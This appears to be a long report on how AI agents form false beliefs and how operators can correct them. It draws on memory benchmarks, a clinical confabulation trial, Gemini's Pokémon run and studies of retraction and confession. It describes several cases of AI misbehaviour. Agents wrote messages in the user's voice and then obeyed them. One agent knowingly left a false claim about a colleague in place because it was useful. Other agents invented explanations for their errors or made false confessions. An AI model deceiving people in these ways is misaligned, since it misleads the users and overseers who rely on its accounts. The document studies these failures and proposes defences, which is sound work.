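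Products that turn conversations into stored facts add errors at several points. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these products on long conversations with 20 simulated users. They could examine the first step, extracting facts, in five of the products. None scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it stored, so this step adds many false memories. When facts changed, the products mainly failed by leaving old facts in place. They missed between 37% and 94% of the updates, but rarely wrote a wrong one (about 1% of cases or fewer). The products gave wrong or invented answers to between 15% and 30% of later questions.

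One of their measures comes close to measuring confabulation. In some conversations, the assistant said something false about the user, and the user neither confirmed nor denied it. The products stored between 19% and 55% of these false statements, and one product stored 71% in a longer version of the test. The product that stored the fewest in the standard version also missed most of the true facts, so it may have stored little overall. A rule against storing the assistant's statements as facts about the user until the user confirms them would address this directly, but the study did not test one.

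### Roles the model can't forge

Some agents have written a message in the user's voice and then obeyed it. To prevent this, the harness should assign every role itself, based on where the text came from. If the model's output contains a marker that opens a user's turn, the harness should still store all of the output as the model's own. *Trusted Message History*, a guide for developers who use the Strands Agents toolkit, gives similar advice about text from outsiders. It warns that a forged tool result in the history can mislead the model about what a tool returned, and recommends building the history only from the developer's own application.

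Labeling messages with the correct roles may not be enough, since models also use a text's style to judge who wrote it. For anything that needs permission, such as publishing an article, the harness can require an approval that arrived through the user's own interface. An imagined "Please deploy" would then have no effect, even if the model thought the user had written it.

Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the context window lets the agent consult it when someone asks how it arrived at a number. This takes space in the window, and no published test shows how many invented explanations it prevents. It can also preserve a bad guess, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's inference that Heifer's staff had reviewed the benefits tool. Retained reasoning needs a label too, so that a later summary does not mix it with what the agent was told.

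## Correcting a false belief once the agent holds it

Grounding won't prevent every false belief, so an operator also needs a way to correct those that form. Telling the agent that it is wrong may not be enough. Families of confabulating patients have long tried this, often without success, but one clinical trial has tested a more systematic form of correction.

### A trial with 20 patients

Mónica Triviño and colleagues at a hospital in Granada treated people who had confabulated for at least three months after a brain injury without improving. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, they report that all 20 acted on their confabulations. Those who could walk tried to leave for work, and some who were partly paralysed had to be restrained because they kept trying to get up.

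Ten patients had nine treatment sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session the patient learned 12 items, such as words, news stories and personal photographs, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. They also had to say, for each item, whether they had seen, heard or imagined it, and whether it came from them or from the therapist. The therapist then went through every answer, right or wrong, and showed the original items again so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. Patients were also told that "not answering is better than guessing".

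Before and after the three weeks, both groups took three test sessions with different material and no feedback. Their average scores were:

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Wrong source given | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

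The treated patients did not improve just by staying silent more often. Five of the waiting patients were treated later and averaged 11.0 confabulations afterwards, while the other five left hospital before they could be treated. According to relatives and therapists, 13 of the 15 treated patients completely stopped acting on confabulations, whereas all ten waiting patients were still doing so at the end of their three weeks.

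The difference between the groups is too large to dismiss, but the trial has several weaknesses. The hospital did not assign patients randomly. It first assigned them in order of arrival, then later put people from the city of Granada on the waiting list and treated those from elsewhere immediately. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the researchers analysed the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest. The waiting group did no alternative activity, so the trial can't separate the effect of feedback from that of nine sessions of practice and attention. Follow-up was also limited. Three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months.

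### What the treatment may have changed

The patients still had poor memories after treatment. They learned and recalled word lists no better than before, although they added fewer false words. Triviño and colleagues infer that the injury had not destroyed the patients' ability to check their memories, because three weeks would be too short to rebuild it.

The researchers place the fault earlier, when a memory first comes to mind. A healthy person notices when several memories compete and starts checking. They suggest that in these patients, one memory prevails without any sense of conflict, so the patients never start checking. On this account, the treatment taught patients to check even when they sensed no conflict.

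This fits the speed of the recovery, but the sessions trained attention, searching and checking together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. Some AI models also had an ability they rarely used unprompted. They could spot a replaced turn in a conversation when asked but hardly ever mentioned it otherwise, though the cause may be quite different.

### When correction is inconsistent

Triviño and colleagues knew of only two earlier treatments, each tried on a single patient. In one, a man pressed a hand-held clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, and therapists rewarded him for doing so. They expected better self-monitoring to reduce his confabulations too, and it did after 51 sessions over three months. In the other, therapists compared the confabulations in a patient's diary with what had happened. That patient improved after 76 sessions over three months, but was having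 conventional rehabilitation at the same time.

Both treatments gave feedback consistently. Triviño and colleagues warn that inconsistent feedback seems to reinforce confabulations, and that arguing with relatives sometimes increases them. Relatives seldom have conclusive evidence, and patients often defend one story by inventing another. StatPearls notes that contradicting patients may prolong confabulation as they try to explain their accounts. The warning about inconsistent feedback rests on clinical observation, since the trial did not compare it with consistent feedback.

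A running agent's parameters stay the same, so it cannot learn from nine sessions the way a patient can, and a correction lasts only as long as some text records it. In the word-pair experiment, telling the models whether their answers were right or wrong did not, on average, make them better at telling sources apart. But that feedback did not include another look at the original items, which the therapist in Granada gave her patients. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to show it the relevant log entry or directory page along with the correction.

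### False beliefs in a Pokémon game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes what can happen when false beliefs get into an agent's working text. A developer built an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro to play *Pokémon Blue*. Its harness replaced the list of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns and condensed those summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals.

At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants tea instead. The agent became convinced several times that it needed the tea, which does not exist in the original, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. Its information was correct for the remake, much as a patient's memory of going to work may be correct for a different year.

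Google's report uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where false information about the game has reached many parts of the agent's context, such as the goals and the summary. The agent could then pursue impossible goals, and the false information often took a very long time to correct. In one example, the agent planned to walk in and out of a house to make a guard move. The report does not count these episodes or give exact durations.

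A second copy of Gemini read the same text every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. This did not reliably help, and the report lists this critic as one cause of the fixations. In a second run, the developer told the agent to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The agent then avoided several of the earlier false beliefs, but may have lost useful knowledge at a few critical points. This single result does not show how to remove a false belief that has already reached the summaries.

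### Do models take back false claims?

No published study appears to measure how often agents withdraw claims about invented meetings or colleagues when someone contradicts them. The 339 withdrawn claims from programming sessions show that agents sometimes back down, but that sample excluded any claims they refused to withdraw.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested whether models retract wrong answers without being asked. In one example, a model wrongly names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, although it gives a different birthplace when asked about her separately. The researchers collected such answers from three small models and let each model continue writing. The models retracted 1.5% to 26% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and question set.

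Yang and Jia then trained probes to estimate whether a model was treating its answer as true at that moment. The probes predicted retraction much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. To test whether this belief affects retraction, the researchers altered the hidden state just after the answer, as in the injected-thought experiments. They added or subtracted the average difference between hidden states after correct and incorrect answers. Pushing the models towards disbelief made them retract more than 70% of all answers, including some correct ones, while pushing them towards belief almost eliminated retraction. So a model may hold the fact that refutes its claim and still treat the claim as true while writing. The study covered facts about the world and excluded reasoning models, which retract far more often.

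An agent can also recognise a falsehood and leave it in place. *Trilemma* (2026) describes a workplace test that involved deception rather than confabulation. An agent acting for an employee called Alice wanted to keep her off a project, so it posted in a shared channel that she would have to learn how such a rollout works, though she had already done two. In its next step, it noted that the statement was false and that it could edit the message, but it left the claim in place because it was useful. A colleague later gave the claim as a reason not to choose Alice, and another agent repeated it.

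OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a version of GPT-5 trained this way hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of tests, and hallucinated without admitting it in only 2.9%. It also confessed in 11% of tests when it had not hallucinated. The method is of limited use against confabulation, because a model won't confess to something it does not know is wrong.

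Outside evidence can help an agent correct errors it has not noticed. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks in which a tool failed or returned damaged data. A program compared each agent's answer with what its tools had returned and, if they did not match, told the agent to revise it. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. A stronger model also supervised the agents as they worked, so the final check accounts for only part of the improvement.

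An earlier version asked a model to judge whether each answer was invented. Of the model's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. Because the agent may be right, an operator should check a claim against records before trying to correct it.

### A repair procedure

Suppose an agent has written that Priya in finance approved the budget, and the operator has established that the firm employs no Priya. The repair has five steps:

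| Step | In this case | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop actions that depend on the belief | hold the orders she supposedly approved | mainly reasoning |
| 2. Correct the notes as well as the conversation | replace the entry that names her | an experiment and two cases |
| 3. Find dependent entries and other agents' copies | check the budget entry and the emails that mention her | experiments with planted falsehoods |
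| 4. Restart from verified state | rebuild the notes from the directory and real messages | small experiments |
| 5. Ask orientation questions | ask fresh copies who approves budgets | reasoning, partly from clinical practice |

None of the experiments involved a colleague whom an agent had invented, so even the better-supported steps rely on some extrapolation.

The first step is to stop the agent from acting on the false belief, because a placed order is harder to undo than a false statement. The harness should block the affected actions itself, since the agent still believes it has approval. A hold also does little harm if the operator turns out to be mistaken. StateWise provides the closest experimental support. It checked doubtful records before an agent acted on them and eliminated unsafe actions in its tests.

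If the operator corrects a false belief only in the conversation, the false note stays in the agent's memory and the agent will read it again in its next session. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false values in an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of them remained, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the altered record. The false values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. Correct records therefore limit the damage from a false one that the operator misses.

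The correction should replace the false entry. Claude Opus 4.1 had the true and false accounts of Heifer's reply side by side in its notes and still used the false one. Leaving out the false claim may not be enough. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose notes placed it in the wrong room and gave the wrong contents for a metal pot. One update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, despite repeated observations that the pot was empty. Later notes omitted that claim without correcting it, and they gave the wrong room again.

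Deleting the approver's name also leaves a gap that the agent may fill with another name. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) compared instructions for agents whose tools had returned nothing usable. The instructions that reduced invention told the agent what it could do instead of answering, much as the therapist in Granada allowed patients not to answer. The new entry could therefore read "Budget approver unknown; ask finance before ordering."

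Finding every copy of a false claim matters because each one can support the belief alone. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, studied scheduling agents that had accepted a false claim that someone was travelling all week, which hostile agents had repeated. When asked again with the whole conversation in view, the scheduling agents gave the false answer 58% of the time. Removing the most influential message reduced this only to 50%, but removing the whole group of messages that supported the claim reduced it to 2%.

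This also affects how an operator traces a belief. Chidichimo measures how necessary message i is by

δᵢ = h(M) − h(M \ {i}),

where h is the support for a claim, M is the full set of messages and M \ {i} is the set without message i. If two notes both name Priya, δ can be close to zero for each of them, because the other note is still there. An operator who deletes one note and sees the claim return should not conclude that the note was harmless.

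If a false belief has spread to other agents, they need to be corrected too. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent spread invented claims to five others through messages and a shared set of web pages. Acceptance hardly changed after that agent stopped spreading the claims. With no correction, 84.4% of the other agents' final answers accepted the claim. Adding pages that refuted it lowered this to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. The agents still had their old memories and the old pages, so the operator should correct those as well as sending a message.

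*Honest but Wrong* (2026) points to an existing format for corrections. A standard for communication between agents includes a "disconfirm" message, which tells the receiver that something it believes is false. "Disregard my last email" is less useful, because the receiver may have saved the claim in its notes without the email it came from.

For the restart, the operator gives a new session only notes that someone or some program has checked. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of restart with an ordinary correction. Two Gemini 2.5 models received an ambiguous request and later an explanation of what the user had meant. Telling a model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised its success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured traces of the mistaken reading. The test was small, most attempts still failed, and the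 mistake concerned the user's wishes rather than the agent's past. Ordinary summaries produced a slightly higher success rate than the full history but left more traces of the mistaken reading, which is a reason not to carry the old summary into the new session.

A restart can also remove true beliefs. When Chidichimo removed the messages behind correct votes in a deduction game, the share of agents repeating those votes fell from 92% to 54%. The operator should keep the old notes where the agent can't access them, and can restore anything useful after checking it.

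The last step is to question the agent much as doctors question disoriented patients about date, place and situation. The agent might have to say what day it is, whom it works with, which tasks are open and who approves budgets. Fresh copies restored from the repaired state should answer. The questions should not mention Priya and, like the Granada test sessions, should also cover material that the correction did not. A few copies should instead get a small order to place, to see whether they look for an approver or invent one.

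### Why agreement is weak evidence

An agent that replies "You're right, there is no Priya" may still act on the false belief. In the tasks studied by Lin and colleagues, acknowledgement was a poor guide to whether models revised their work to fit the correction. In programming tasks, models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they acknowledged it 84.0% of the time and revised 94.3% of the time.

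Models also admit to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, including a habit of inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If an operator challenges a true claim, the agent may therefore apologize for it, and the operator may then delete a correct note.

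The figures for OpenAI's trained model show how much this can matter. It admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but also confessed in about 21% of the tests where it had not hallucinated. If 5% of an agent's claims were false and the same rates applied, the proportion of its confessions that were correct would be

(0.05 × 0.93) / (0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.21) ≈ 0.19.

About four in five confessions would be false. Real rates will differ, but the example shows why an operator should check the records even after the agent has confessed.

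An agent that accepts a correction can also invent an explanation for its mistake. Claudius stopped claiming to be a person, but explained the episode with a meeting that never took place. If an agent says it confused Priya with someone in another department, that is a new claim, and the operator should look for the other person before adding the explanation to the notes. It is safer to record only what the evidence shows, such as "No Priya in the staff directory on 6 May; origin of the name unknown."

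The agent's next actions are better evidence of whether the correction worked. The agents looking for o3's mailing list kept searching for days after people had told them it did not exist. If the repaired agent stops writing to Priya and asks finance who approves the budget, the correction has at least changed its behaviour. The operator should check again after the next compaction, because the notes may still contain a copy of the false belief that everyone missed.
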